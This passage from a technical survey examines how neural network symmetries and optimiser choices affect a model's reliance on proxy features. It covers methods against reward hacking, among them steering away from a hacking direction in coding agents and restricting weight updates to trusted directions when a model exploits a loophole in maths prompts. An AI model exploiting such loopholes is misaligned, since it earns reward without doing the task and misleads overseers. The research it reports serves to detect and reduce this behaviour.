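The direction u also captures more than hacking. The vectors for hacking and for declining to hack had a cosine similarity of 0.35, apparently because both kinds of sentence tend to come just before the model acts. Subtracting one from the other removes part of this shared component, but moving away from u still pushes the model towards finishing the task, so some of the effect may come from submitting sooner. Steering the model along u towards hacking while it wrote short stories made the characters lie more often, so the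 direction may partly represent dishonesty in general.

The same direction reduced hacking from 42% to 28% on 309 requests unrelated to agentic coding, after the researchers tuned its strength on 91 other examples. A vector trained towards a new set of statements reduced hacking to 6%, but the share of degenerate answers rose from 4% to 11%.

Meek and colleagues used the direction u only while the model was running, because training against a detector can change how the model represents a feature so that the detector misses it. They therefore didn't test whether steering can stop a model from learning to hack. They also studied one model, mainly on one set of coding tasks, and steered along one direction at a time, although hacking may occupy a larger subspace. Finding u required transcripts of a model already caught hacking, which were slow to collect because each run took about three hours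 on a GPU.

### Restricting the updates

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, constrain changes to the weights rather than the representation. Their method, trusted-direction gradient alignment, limits the directions of the updates, whereas a penalty for moving away from a reference policy limits how much the model's outputs change.

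Let ΔW be the total change in a weight matrix since the start of training. A singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple parts, from the largest to the smallest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For an input h, part i adds σᵢ(vᵢ · h)uᵢ to the layer's output, so vᵢ determines which inputs trigger a change and uᵢ determines the direction of that change.

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt that earned reward without a real solution. They compared the leading direction u₁ at step 20 with the one at step 80. In a clean run, the average cosine between them was about 0.8, a rotation of about 37 degrees. In a run where the model learned to hack, the cosine was roughly 0.2 lower for nearly every type of weight matrix, a rotation of about 53 degrees. In some layers of the hacking run it fell below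 0.1, making the two directions almost perpendicular. Larger rotation accompanied hacking in this setting, but it might also occur when a model learns a legitimate new skill.

The method first trains the model on clean solutions for a small number of steps and takes the K leading output directions of the resulting change in each weight matrix. These form the columns of a matrix U. During reinforcement learning, it replaces each gradient G with

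UΛUᵀG,

where Λ is a diagonal matrix that weights each direction by its share of the K singular values. With K = 1, every update can move the layer's output only along the single trusted direction.

Ordinary reinforcement learning reached a proxy reward of about 0.9 within about 50 steps by exploiting the loophole. With one trusted direction, the policy had not reached that level after 400 steps, and with five or ten, it did not exploit the loophole until about step 200. The table gives the true reward, measured without the loophole. Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients, and sharpness-aware minimisation favours solutions in flat regions of the loss.

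| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

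Judging by the batch size, one pass takes roughly 95 steps, so the last column comes from just before step 200. The method only delayed hacking in the policies with five or ten trusted directions, and the column doesn't show how they performed once hacking began.

The projection also discards part of every gradient, and when there are several directions, Λ shrinks what remains, so some of the delay may reflect smaller updates. A comparison with the same number of random directions would help settle this, but Deng and colleagues don't report one. They describe the work as preliminary, and it covers one three-billion-parameter model and one kind of loophole.

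The designer doesn't have to identify the loophole but needs clean solutions to train on first. If a proxy also predicts the right answer in those solutions, the trusted directions may include ones that serve the proxy. The method also leaves the input side of each update unconstrained, and in the running example the input side alone determines whether the readout's score comes from a or b. The method would not help there, because the readout has a single output and therefore only one possible output direction, so the projected gradient is the same as the original.

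## How neural parameter symmetries differ from physical gauge theories

Cain and several other researchers call the freedom to replace h(x) with Dh(x) and W with WD⁻¹ a "gauge" freedom. In physics, a gauge symmetry relates different mathematical descriptions of the same state of affairs, and physicists use whichever description is most convenient. The comparison holds for the outputs of a finished network, but it fails for training, because a representation's coordinates help determine how heavily the next readout relies on a proxy. A designer worried about proxies therefore can't ignore the coordinates.

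### Electromagnetism as a gauge theory

Physicists describe a charged particle such as an electron by a field φ, which assigns a complex number to every point x in space and time. Each complex number has a size and an angle, called its phase. Only differences in phase have observable effects, so the field has a global symmetry: turning the phase by the same angle everywhere makes no physical difference.

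A gauge symmetry allows a different angle α(x) at every point:

φ(x) → exp(iα(x)) φ(x).

By itself, this change would alter the physics. The equations compare φ at neighbouring points through its derivative, and the derivative of the new field contains an extra term proportional to ∂α. Electromagnetism has a second field, the potential A, which changes at the same time:

A_μ(x) → A_μ(x) + ∂_μα(x),

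where μ stands for time or one of the three directions in space. In units where the particle's charge is 1, the derivative of φ enters the equations only in the combination (∂_μ − iA_μ)φ, in which the two extra terms cancel. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, give these transformation rules in a form that also covers other symmetry groups.

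Since A depends on the arbitrary choice of α, nobody can measure its value at a point. But the field strength F_μν = ∂_μA_ν − ∂_νA_μ is the same for every α, because the order of the two derivatives of α doesn't matter. Its components are the electric and magnetic fields.

The same structure is easier to picture on a grid of points, which Rayat, Li and Chern (2026), in *Gauge-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Lattice Gauge Theories*, use to introduce the subject. Each link between neighbouring sites i and j carries a variable U_ij that converts the convention at one site into the convention at the other. If every site changes its convention by its own gᵢ, the links change by

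U_ij → gᵢ U_ij gⱼ†,

where gⱼ† undoes gⱼ. For electromagnetism, these variables are just angles. Suppose the four links around a square carry 10°, 20°, 30° and 40°, which add up to 100°. Turning the phase by 50° at the corner where the first link starts and the last one ends changes those two links to 60° and −10°. The total is still 100°, and it corresponds to the magnetic flux through the square.

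The potential describes physical fields as well as a choice of convention. Charges and currents affect how the electric and magnetic fields change, and the fields exert forces on the charges. Light is a wave in these fields and can travel where there are no charges.

Many philosophers of physics think that a theory with symmetries contains "excess structure". Bradley and Weatherall (2025), in *We Have Never Been Sophisticated*, argue that a symmetry alone doesn't establish this. They discuss Neil Dewar's example of a theory that classifies every glove as left or right. Swapping the two labels leaves the theory intact, which suggests replacing it with a theory that records only which gloves match. Whether the replacement loses anything depends on what facts the theory is supposed to express. Similarly, the coordinates of a network's representation are redundant if we only want to know what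 the finished model outputs, but they matter if we also want to know what it would learn from further training.

### The exact symmetries of a network

Zhao and colleagues list the changes to the weights that preserve a network's output on every input. Some apply to ordinary layers and others to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. A head multiplies each token's representation by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much of the second token's value the first receives. A fourth matrix, W_O, converts the result back to the main representation.

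| Part of the network | Changes that preserve every output | Continuous dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear layers with h units between them | Any invertible matrix, undone in the next layer | h² |
| ReLU layer with h units | Reordering the units; multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c | h |
| Tanh layer with h units | Reordering the units; flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights | 0 |
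| Queries and keys of size d | Any invertible matrix S on the queries and its inverse transpose on the keys | d² |
| Values and output matrix of a head of size d | Any invertible matrix, undone in W_O | d² |

The rescaling works for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. The symmetry of the queries and keys exists because the head uses them only through their dot product. If an invertible matrix S changes q to Sq and k to (Sᵀ)⁻¹k, the dot product stays the same, since (Sq)ᵀ(Sᵀ)⁻¹k = qᵀSᵀ(Sᵀ)⁻¹k = qᵀk. François and Ravera apply the same matrix to both, so they allow only rotations and reflections. Reordering the heads of a layer is also a symmetry.

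These appear to be all the symmetries that attention normally has. *Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention* proves that, for generic weights, multi-head attention has no symmetries beyond these changes of basis and the reordering of heads. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) had identified the same symmetry group.

Many language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product then depends on how far apart two tokens are. A matrix S preserves all these dot products only if it commutes with the rotations, so it can only rotate and rescale each pair. For a head of size 64, this reduces the query–key symmetry from 4,096 dimensions to 64. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for coordinates that make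 a model's numbers easier to compress, considers only rotations. RoPE leaves them only one angle per pair, or 32 in a head of size 64, which the paper judges too few to be useful. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) finds that sinusoidal position encodings, the other common type it studies, by contrast preserve the symmetries of plain attention.

The symmetry group is small compared with the network. According to *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, a transformer with 110 million parameters has over 1.1 million redundant dimensions, or about 1% of the total. This is consistent with a model that has 12 layers of 12 heads of size 64, since each of the 144 heads contributes 2 × 64² = 8,192 dimensions, for a total of about 1.18 million. With RoPE, the same model would have about 600,000.

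### Elementwise non-linearities

A purely linear layer with 3,072 units would have a symmetry of 9.4 million dimensions, but a ReLU layer of the same size has only 3,072 dimensions, one for rescaling each unit. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so the network has a preferred set of coordinates. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45° first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotation has changed the computation. GeLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that many transformers use, doesn't have even the rescaling symmetry.

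*GaugeQuant* encounters this obstacle in the transformer's feed-forward layers. The matrix after the non-linearity can undo a rotation R, but the matrix before the non-linearity can't produce R, so the network would have to perform part of the rotation as a separate step every time it runs.

Normalisation layers also restrict the symmetry of the main representation. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) therefore allows only rotations that leave this direction fixed. François and Ravera also write that layer normalisation reduces the symmetry. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* reports that the symmetries persist through it, but this claim is compatible with theirs because it concerns changes of basis inside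 a head, which cancel before the output reaches a normalisation layer.

### One transformation for every input

In electromagnetism, the angle α(x) can vary from point to point. If a network's input x takes the place of the point, the corresponding change would be h(x) → D(x)h(x), with a different matrix for each input. But the network uses the same readout for every input, so the readout can't undo a change that varies between inputs. Suppose the network in the running example, with readout (0.1, 0.3), starts storing 2b instead of b for half of its inputs. Those inputs now need a second weight of 0.15, while the others still need 0.3. A single readout can't have both weights, so the outputs change.

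Normalisation layers are a partial exception. They measure each vector's length before rescaling it, so they undo a change in length even if the change varies between inputs, but they can't undo a change of direction. A symmetry can therefore apply to all inputs at once, like the global phase of the electron field, but in general it can't vary freely between them.

The comparison works better between layers than between inputs. In a deep linear network, each layer l can have its own change of basis gₗ, and the weight matrix between two layers changes by

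Wₗ → gₗ₊₁ Wₗ gₗ⁻¹.

This is the rule for link variables on a grid, with layers as sites and weight matrices as links. The product of all the matrices from input to output, which is the function the network computes, remains unchanged.

Each transformer block adds its output to its input through a skip connection, so every layer has to use the same coordinates for the main representation. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* adds a rotation to each skip connection, which lets the coordinates change from layer to layer. These rotations also behave like link variables, but they form a chain without closed loops. Changing the coordinates one layer at a time can therefore turn all of them into the identity, leaving nothing like a magnetic field.

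An ordinary transformer doesn't need the rotations to work, and they have no equation of motion. The compensating change to W in the original reparameterisation doesn't introduce a new field either, since WD⁻¹ is another setting of weights the network already has. The physicists François and Ravera use gauge theory as a source of methods, and they say explicitly that they aren't claiming transformers have gauge symmetries in the field-theoretic sense.

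Some networks respect a true local symmetry because their data have one. Rayat and colleagues build a network that takes the link variables of a simulated gauge field as inputs and whose layers respect an independent transformation at every site. This symmetry belongs to the physical system that the data describe, and it holds for any values of the weights.

### Flat directions that belong to one solution

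Electromagnetism's gauge symmetry applies to every configuration of the fields, but much of the freedom in a network's weights exists only at particular weight settings or on particular data. In the running example, moving the weights along (3, −1) leaves the loss unchanged only because b = 3a in every training example, not because of the architecture.

ReLU networks have many flat directions, which are changes to the parameters that leave the training loss unchanged. Suppose a neuron responds only to rulers in photographs, and no training photograph contains one. The neuron's output is always zero in training, so its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the loss. But they can affect the network's output on a new photograph that contains a ruler. Other neurons may be active on every input, so ReLU leaves their values unchanged. We can apply any invertible matrix to this group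 of neurons and undo it in the next layer. If the neurons are always active only on the training data, this transformation can also change the network's behaviour on new inputs.

Some symmetries of a single solution preserve the output on every input. For example, if no possible input can activate a neuron, its outgoing weights can change without affecting the output. Zhao and colleagues describe several such "hidden" symmetries of ReLU networks, and explain that the number of free directions can differ even between two settings of the weights that compute the same function. The architecture's symmetries therefore give only a lower bound on what the objective leaves undetermined. They also exclude the directions that matter most for proxies, which preserve the output on the training data but change it elsewhere.

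### What probes and similarity measures read

Physicists treat only gauge-invariant quantities as observable. Researchers who study networks often measure quantities that depend on the coordinates. The cosine similarity of two representations u and v is uᵀv/(|u||v|). After a change of coordinates D, it becomes

uᵀGv / √((uᵀGu)(vᵀGv)), with G = DᵀD,

which is the same as before for every pair of vectors only if D is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with a uniform rescaling.

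Using a small image classifier with 68% accuracy, Cain measured how the effect grows with the condition number of D, which is its greatest stretch divided by its smallest. At a condition number of 1, nothing changed. At 20, cosine similarities moved by 0.08 on average, and 37% of the inputs had a different nearest neighbour. Every prediction stayed the same. Cain inserted these transformations deliberately at one layer, so the figures show what can happen but don't estimate how much coordinates vary between networks trained in practice.

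A probe's weights also change with the coordinates, from V to VD⁻¹. The best accuracy any linear probe can reach stays the same, but the length of the probe's weight vector and its angle to another probe's weight vector do not. An intervention's effect on the output also stays the same, provided that we express the intervention in the new coordinates too.

Cosine similarity still reflects how gradient descent would generalise in a given set of coordinates, even though it isn't a property of the function the network computes. In the running example, the ordinary input (1, 3) and the shifted input (1, −3) have cosine similarity (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. If the network stores b/3, the same inputs become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their similarity is 0. A readout trained from zero in each set of coordinates gives the shifted input these same scores, because gradient descent here ends at the readout h₁/|h₁|²,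 where h₁ is the ordinary input. That readout gives another input h₂ the score h₁·h₂/|h₁|², which is their cosine similarity when the two inputs have equal length.

### The optimiser depends on the coordinates

The difference that matters most for proxies is that two equivalent networks may not remain equivalent during training, whereas electromagnetic states that differ only by a choice of gauge remain physically equivalent as they evolve.

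In the running example, a readout trained from zero gives the proxy 90% of the score when the network stores b but only 50% when it stores b/3, even though both readouts start as the same function, scoring every input zero. Dividing b by three makes the gradient for its weight three times smaller, and each unit of that weight adds a third as much to the score. Measured as a weight on b, the proxy's weight therefore learns nine times more slowly.

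By the salience formula, storing b/10 would reduce the proxy's share to about 8%. A designer who knew which coordinate held the proxy could therefore reduce reliance on it by shrinking that coordinate before training the readout.

Gradient descent respects rotations, but other optimisers may not. Adam, one of the most widely used, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. In the running example, the gradient is always a multiple of (1, 3), so both weights take equal steps (ignoring a small constant that Adam adds for stability). Training from zero ends at (0.25, 0.25), with the proxy supplying 75% of the score. If the network first rotates the representation so that the training data lie along the first axis, only one weight has a gradient, and Adam ends at the same function as gradient descent.

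| Coordinates of the representation | Gradient descent: proxy's share, score at a = 1, b = −3 | Adam: proxy's share, score at a = 1, b = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 90%, −0.8 | 75%, −0.5 |
| (a, b/3) | 50%, 0 | 50%, 0 |
| Rotated so that training data lie on one axis | 90%, −0.8 | 90%, −0.8 |

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) studies this dependence on rotations in larger models. If a loss depends on two matrices U and V only through UVᵀ, then multiplying both on the right by a rotation Q does not change the loss. Singh calls an optimiser equivariant if the original and rotated matrices keep the same product throughout training. Gradient descent is equivariant, and so is "scalar-Adam", a version of Adam that uses one shared estimate of gradient size for all the weights. Adam is not equivariant because squaring each coordinate of a gradient and then rotating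 gives a different result from rotating first.

Singh tested the effect with pairs of "twins", small transformers that learned addition modulo 47. Both twins started with the same function, data and optimiser, but one had the coordinates inside each attention head randomly rotated. For comparison, other pairs differed only by a perturbation of 10⁻⁷ in the weights. With Adam, the rotated twins differed about ten thousand times as much as the perturbed ones after the first step, and by the end of training their products W_QᵀW_K, which don't depend on the coordinates, were 56% apart. With gradient descent and scalar-Adam, the rotated twins differed no more than the perturbed ones.

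Models with different weights can still perform equally well. Singh ran the same test on low-rank adapters, small pairs of matrices that developers train on top of a frozen model. Adam separated these twins too, but their losses on held-out text differed by only 0.0008 nats. The transformer experiments don't measure reliance on a proxy, so they show that Adam can select a different solution, but not whether that solution is better or worse.

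A second experiment shows that the choice of solution can matter. Singh trained models to reconstruct a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it, so infinitely many matrices fitted the measurements perfectly. Adam's relative error was 0.570, compared with 0.201 for scalar-Adam. A version of Adam that restores the rotation symmetry but still uses different step sizes for different rows had an error of 0.461, so only about 30% of the gap came from breaking the symmetry.

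Rotation symmetry also does not protect against proxies. Gradient descent has this symmetry and still gives the proxy 90% of the score. Muon, an optimiser that also has this symmetry, can be more prone to fitting spurious features on some data, according to work by Dragutinović and colleagues that Singh cites.

### Weight decay

Developers often add weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Rescaling the weights can change this penalty even when it leaves the original loss the same. For example, a ReLU neuron with an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 1 has a penalty of 16 + 1 = 17. Rescaling both weights to 2 leaves the output the same but reduces the penalty to 8. Among these rescalings, weight decay therefore favours equal weights. It doesn't favour any particular rotation, because rotating a matrix leaves the sum of its squared entries the same. Consistent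 with this, Singh finds that weight decay doesn't change which optimisers pass the rotation test.

Weight decay can also increase reliance on a proxy. Suppose training in the running example starts with the intended readout, (1, 0). Without weight decay, the readout stays there because the loss is already zero. With a small amount of weight decay, it drifts along the unobserved direction towards the shortest weight vector that fits the data, which is (0.1, 0.3). In the coordinates (a, b/3), it would drift towards (0.5, 0.5). So among readouts that fit the data equally well, the one that weight decay selects depends on the choice of coordinates.

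Training can also select the coordinates of the representation. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input through an intermediate representation. The paper proves that training selects the invertible map that the network's final layer undoes. This choice determines whether the distances between representations agree from one run to the next. Preregistered tests confirmed the main predictions in the models the theory covers, but results from other trained networks contradicted several of them.

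### Conserved quantities

In physics, continuous symmetries are closely connected with conservation laws. Networks have a version of this too. The loss doesn't change along a symmetry direction, so its gradient has no component in that direction. Consider a ReLU neuron with one incoming weight u and one outgoing weight v, both positive. Rescaling moves the weights in the direction (u, −v). Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights always move at right angles to this direction. Writing u̇ and v̇ for their rates of change,

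u·u̇ − v·v̇ = 0,

and so u² − v² stays constant throughout training. In the running example, the corresponding quantity is 3w₁ − w₂, which measures the position along the unobserved direction (3, −1).

Finite step sizes and weight decay both break these conservation laws. With step size η, each update multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²g², where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the product uv. Weight decay shrinks u² − v² steadily towards zero.

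Some alignment researchers argue that conserved quantities such as u² − v² provide little information about a network. In physics, systems with different values of a conserved quantity usually behave differently. For example, a ball of gas with high energy and angular momentum behaves very differently from one with low values of both. But networks that differ only by a rescaling have different values of u² − v² and compute the same function. On this view, a conserved quantity is just a coordinate along a direction in which the loss is flat, and it carries no information about what the model has learned.

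The argument is convincing for a finished model, but the conserved quantity can affect what a model learns during training. In the earlier example with the score uva + wb, the proxy b ends with about 94% of the score when training starts from u = v = 0.1 and w = 0. Starting from u = 1 and v = 0.01 instead gives the same initial function, because uv is still 0.01, but u² − v² is now about 1 instead of 0. The larger u makes v learn about as fast as w, and training with small steps ends at about uv = 0.54 and w = 0.46. The rescaling therefore cuts the model's reliance on the proxy by about half.

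### Noether's two theorems

Emmy Noether's two theorems of 1918 established the general connection between symmetries and conservation laws. They apply to systems whose equations of motion follow from an action, a quantity that is stationary along the physical path. Gradient flow doesn't ordinarily follow from an action, so the conservation of u² − v² is an analogue of a Noether conservation law. Its derivation uses only the fact that the gradient is perpendicular to the symmetry direction.

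Noether's first theorem covers symmetries with a fixed number of parameters, such as turning the phase of φ by the same angle everywhere. Each parameter gives a conserved quantity, which in this case is electric charge. The second theorem covers symmetries that involve an arbitrary function, such as α(x). It gives identities that connect the equations of motion to one another. In electromagnetism, the identity is

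∂_μ∂_νF^μν = 0 (summed over μ and ν),

which is true for every potential A because swapping the two indices of F reverses its sign.

The identity means the equations for A aren't independent, so they can't fully determine its future. Two potentials can be identical today and differ tomorrow by ∂α, where α is a function that is zero until then. Physicists accept this because the equations do determine the electric and magnetic fields, and only those are observable.

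A network's symmetries resemble those in the first theorem, because a matrix D has a fixed number of entries. Gradient descent also determines every weight at every step, given the starting weights, the data and the order of the examples. This includes combinations of weights that have no effect on any output, which can then influence later learning, as the larger u did.

### Accounts that define a connection and curvature

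Some researchers take the comparison with gauge theory much further. Gauge theory is formulated mathematically on a fibre bundle, which is a base space with a second space, the fibre, attached to every point. In electromagnetism, the base is spacetime and the fibre contains the possible phases at a point. A connection is a rule for carrying a phase from one point to another, which is what A provides. If a phase changes when carried around a small loop, the connection has curvature, which is the field strength F.

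Wang and Wang (2026), in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, build a bundle from a transformer's weights. Each point of the base is a distinct function, and the fibre above it contains all the weight settings that the attention symmetries map to one another. Their connection is based on the ordinary distance between weight vectors, and under it, movement between functions must be at right angles to the fibres. They report that this connection generally has non-zero curvature, so if the weights follow it while the network's function goes around a closed loop, they can end at a different point in the fibre from where they started.

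Similarly, a falling cat can turn over in mid-air by moving through a cycle of shapes that ends where it began, even though its total angular momentum is zero throughout.

Transformers have a real connection with curvature, but its base is a space of possible networks rather than spacetime, and training follows a single path through it. The architecture and the chosen measure of distance fix the curvature, whereas an electromagnetic field changes in response to charges. Choosing a measure of distance also means choosing coordinates, because dividing a feature by three and multiplying its weight by three changes the lengths and angles in weight space.

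Gradient flow on a fixed loss can't take the network's function around a closed loop, because the loss keeps falling, and closing the loop would require it to return to its starting value. A loop becomes possible when the loss function changes, for instance if a developer fine-tunes a model on new data and then trains it back to its original behaviour.

*The Geometry of Semantic Space* (Liang, 2026) uses the positions of tokens in a text as the base, which is more like space and time. The fibre at each position contains the vectors of an attention head, and RoPE provides the connection by specifying how to rotate a vector when comparing two positions. Positions lie along a line, so the connection can't have curvature. Software can therefore rotate each query and key according to its own position and then take an ordinary dot product, with no further rotation between positions.

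Liang describes RoPE as a fixed background and contrasts it with the connections of physical gauge theories, which have their own action and respond to matter. Liang also presents the geometry as a way to describe transformers and does not claim that they are continuous physical systems.

The path-dependence that Wang and Wang describe could still have practical consequences. If a pair of matrices starts with UᵀU = VᵀV, movement at right angles to the fibres preserves this equality, so a closed loop can change the pair only by a rotation. The rotation doesn't affect the model's outputs or how gradient descent would change its function in later training, but with Adam the rotated model could learn something different.

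## Objectives modelled on gauge invariance

Requiring an objective to ignore any redundant coordinates in a network's weights would not by itself block proxies, because ordinary objectives already meet this requirement. A loss or reward usually depends on the weights only through the model's outputs, and a reparameterisation leaves every output the same, whether or not the model uses proxies.

### What the requirement excludes

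Suppose a designer adds a penalty to the running example that compares the score before and after a change of coordinates D:

E |WD⁻¹Dh(x) − Wh(x)|².

This penalty is zero for every readout, including the intended readout (1, 0) and the readouts (0.1, 0.3) and (0, 1/3), which rely mostly or entirely on the proxy. Testing more choices of D doesn't help, because every function has equivalent descriptions. The requirement excludes no function, so it can't rule out those that use a proxy.

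Penalties on the weights, such as weight decay, change under reparameterisation. A designer can make such a penalty invariant by taking its lowest value over all weights that compute the same function. For a ReLU neuron with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v, the lowest value of u² + v² for a fixed product uv is 2|uv|. This penalty favours some functions over others, but only because it favours small outputs, and a designer could have defined it without symmetry.

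A designer's one remaining option is to try to use the redundancy to influence which of the equally good readouts training reaches, since the coordinates can affect this.

### Soft gauge fixing

Gauge fixing means choosing one representative from each set of equivalent descriptions. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, does this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of H neurons. Let n₁ᵢ and n₂ᵢ be the lengths of neuron i's incoming and outgoing weight vectors. Rescaling the neuron changes their ratio but not their product. The method adds λ times the following penalty to the loss (omitting a small constant for stability):

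(1/H) Σᵢ (ln n₁ᵢ − ln n₂ᵢ)².

Any function the network can compute has a version with zero penalty, so the penalty doesn't rule out any function, but it can still change the function during training. Rescaling changed the earlier neuron's weights from 4 and 1 to 2 and 2 without changing its output. But gradient flow on the penalty alone keeps u² + v² constant, so both weights end at about 2.92 and their product rises from 4 to 8.5. Terin's equations include this effect, which is small only when the weights are nearly balanced.

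Balancing the weights can therefore raise or lower a proxy's share. In the earlier example with the score uva + wb, rescaling u and v from 1 and 0.01 to 0.1 each before training raises the proxy's share from 46% to 94%. A very strong penalty would instead move both weights to about 0.71 before the task loss had much effect, and training would then give the proxy about 22%.

Terin tested the penalty on a regression task with one input and 20 hidden neurons. At a step size of 0.02, training was unstable without the penalty and stable with λ = 0.2, but the penalty raised the validation error from 0.521 to 0.568. At a step size of 0.01, λ = 0.05 made almost no difference to the validation error, while λ = 0.5 raised it from 0.517 to 0.63. Terin presents the work as a study of how redundancy affects the stability of training and doesn't claim large gains in accuracy. The task has no proxy feature,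 so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would change how much a model relies on one.

### Gauge-equivariant preconditioning

*Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) changes the optimiser instead of the loss, to reduce Adam's dependence on the coordinates. The method, DDC, splits each gradient into a part along the symmetry directions and a remainder. Along each symmetry direction, it uses one step size or takes no step. For the remainder, it keeps Adam's separate step sizes, but in coordinates that change with the symmetry. Two equivalent networks then stay equivalent during training. This holds exactly for rescalings and for shifts of all the output scores. Shirodkar's Adam version for rotations of attention heads is approximate, with a drift of up to 0.001 over 20 steps.

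One test used a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113. Adding the same vector to every row of its readout shifts all the output scores equally, so the predicted probabilities don't change and the component shared by all rows is redundant. AdamW, a standard version of Adam, increased this component by 19% over 8,000 steps, while DDC held it fixed. The rest of the readout had the same overall size under both optimisers.

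A common remedy for this drift, a penalty called z-loss, made it worse. The redundant component grew to seven times its initial size with the penalty and three times without it. The penalty produces a small but steady gradient along the redundant direction, which Adam rescales into a full-sized step.

The larger tests compared DDC with the optimiser it was built on.

| Task | Base optimiser | Measure | Without DDC | With DDC |
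|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, many passes over 10 million tokens | AdamW | Validation loss minus training loss | 5.88 | 0.67 |
| Image classifier, ImageNet-100 | AdamW | Validation loss | 2.12 | 1.71 |
| 24-layer transformer, modular arithmetic | Muon | Runs that learned to generalise | 0 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

The image classifiers had the same accuracy despite the difference in loss. With Muon, DDC applies more weight decay than the nominal setting. On a smaller arithmetic task, plain Muon with the same effective weight decay learned about as fast as DDC (4,120 steps versus 4,160). But DDC generalised in all three runs, and plain Muon in at most one of three. The 24-layer runs matched only the nominal weight decay, so the extra decay may explain part of the gap in those runs.

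These results are good evidence that an optimiser's treatment of redundancy can affect which solution it reaches. But the validation examples came from the same source as the training examples, so the results can't show whether a solution relies on a proxy.

An optimiser that fits the data must depend in some way on the coordinates. Suppose the network in the running example stores (10a − 3b, b) instead of (a, b). In the training data b = 3a, so the first number still equals a and every training representation is the same as before. Gradient descent from zero therefore ends at (0.1, 0.3) again. But this readout computes 0.1(10a − 3b) + 0.3b = a, which is the intended score on every input.

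An optimiser that didn't depend on coordinates would have to reach the same function in both cases, despite starting from zero and receiving identical numbers. That is possible only if w₁ = 0. Storing (a, 2b − 3a) also leaves the training representations unchanged, so the same reasoning requires w₂ = 0. Only the zero readout meets both conditions, and it doesn't fit the data. DDC avoids this problem by respecting a smaller set of coordinate changes, such as rescalings and rotations. Its remaining dependence on coordinates still affects which readout it reaches.

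### Redundant parameters with a chosen bias

In *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) deliberately add redundant parameters so that training favours particular weights without a penalty in the loss. In the simplest case, they replace a weight w with a product uv. Finite training steps shrink u² − v², and noisy gradients keep it shrinking until u and v are nearly equal in size. Among these balanced pairs, the volume of parameter space that gives a weight near w is proportional to 1/|w|, so training favours weights near zero. This argument assumes that w changes much faster than u² − v².

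To favour other values, they choose a differentiable function P of the complex number ζ = u + iv. The imaginary part of P, up to a constant factor, becomes the weight, and the real part becomes the quantity that gradient flow conserves. This works because the two parts have perpendicular gradients. The corresponding volume becomes infinite where the derivative of P is zero, so the designer places those points at the desired weights. For weights of +1 and −1, they use P = ζ³ + 3ζ, which gives

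w = ½v(3u² − v² + 3).

At u = 0, setting v = ±1 gives w = ±1.

They tested this on a simulated system of 60 magnetic spins, with a coupling of +1 or −1 between each of the 1,770 pairs. The task was to recover the couplings from 1,062 energy measurements. That is too few for ordinary regression to determine them, and its total error was 893, or about 0.5 per coupling. The new parametrisation recovered the couplings almost exactly, and so did an ordinary model with an explicit penalty favouring ±1. The ten runs used the same couplings, measurements and starting weights, and the researchers chose the training settings by comparing the results with the true couplings.

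The experiment shows that a designer can use redundancy to select the right solution, but the designer had to know what the right weights looked like. A general preference for weights near zero could make the running example worse, since (1, 0) and (0, 1/3) each have one zero weight. If we write both weights as products and start every factor at 0.1, gradient flow ends at about (0.03, 0.32), and the proxy's share rises from 90% to 97%. A parametrisation that favoured zero only for w₂ would help, but a designer who knew enough to choose it could delete b instead.

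### Moral gauge theory

*Moral gauge theory* (Diacoumis, 2025), a post its author calls speculative, applies the analogy to the reward instead of the network's weights. It addresses the worry that a reward model fitted to human ratings will fail when an AI system encounters situations unlike its training data. Averaging over many raters may reduce the effect of moods and moral disagreements, but it doesn't ensure that the reward extends correctly to new cases.

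The proposal treats the reward as a field that assigns a moral score to every point in a space of meanings. Training would minimise an action with one term that grows when texts with similar meanings get very different scores and another that encodes moral principles. Moral frameworks act as coordinates for the scores, and the choice of framework can vary from one meaning to another. A connection translates scores between frameworks, as the electromagnetic potential does for phases. Diacoumis interprets whatever stays the same when the framework changes as moral truth that all the frameworks share.

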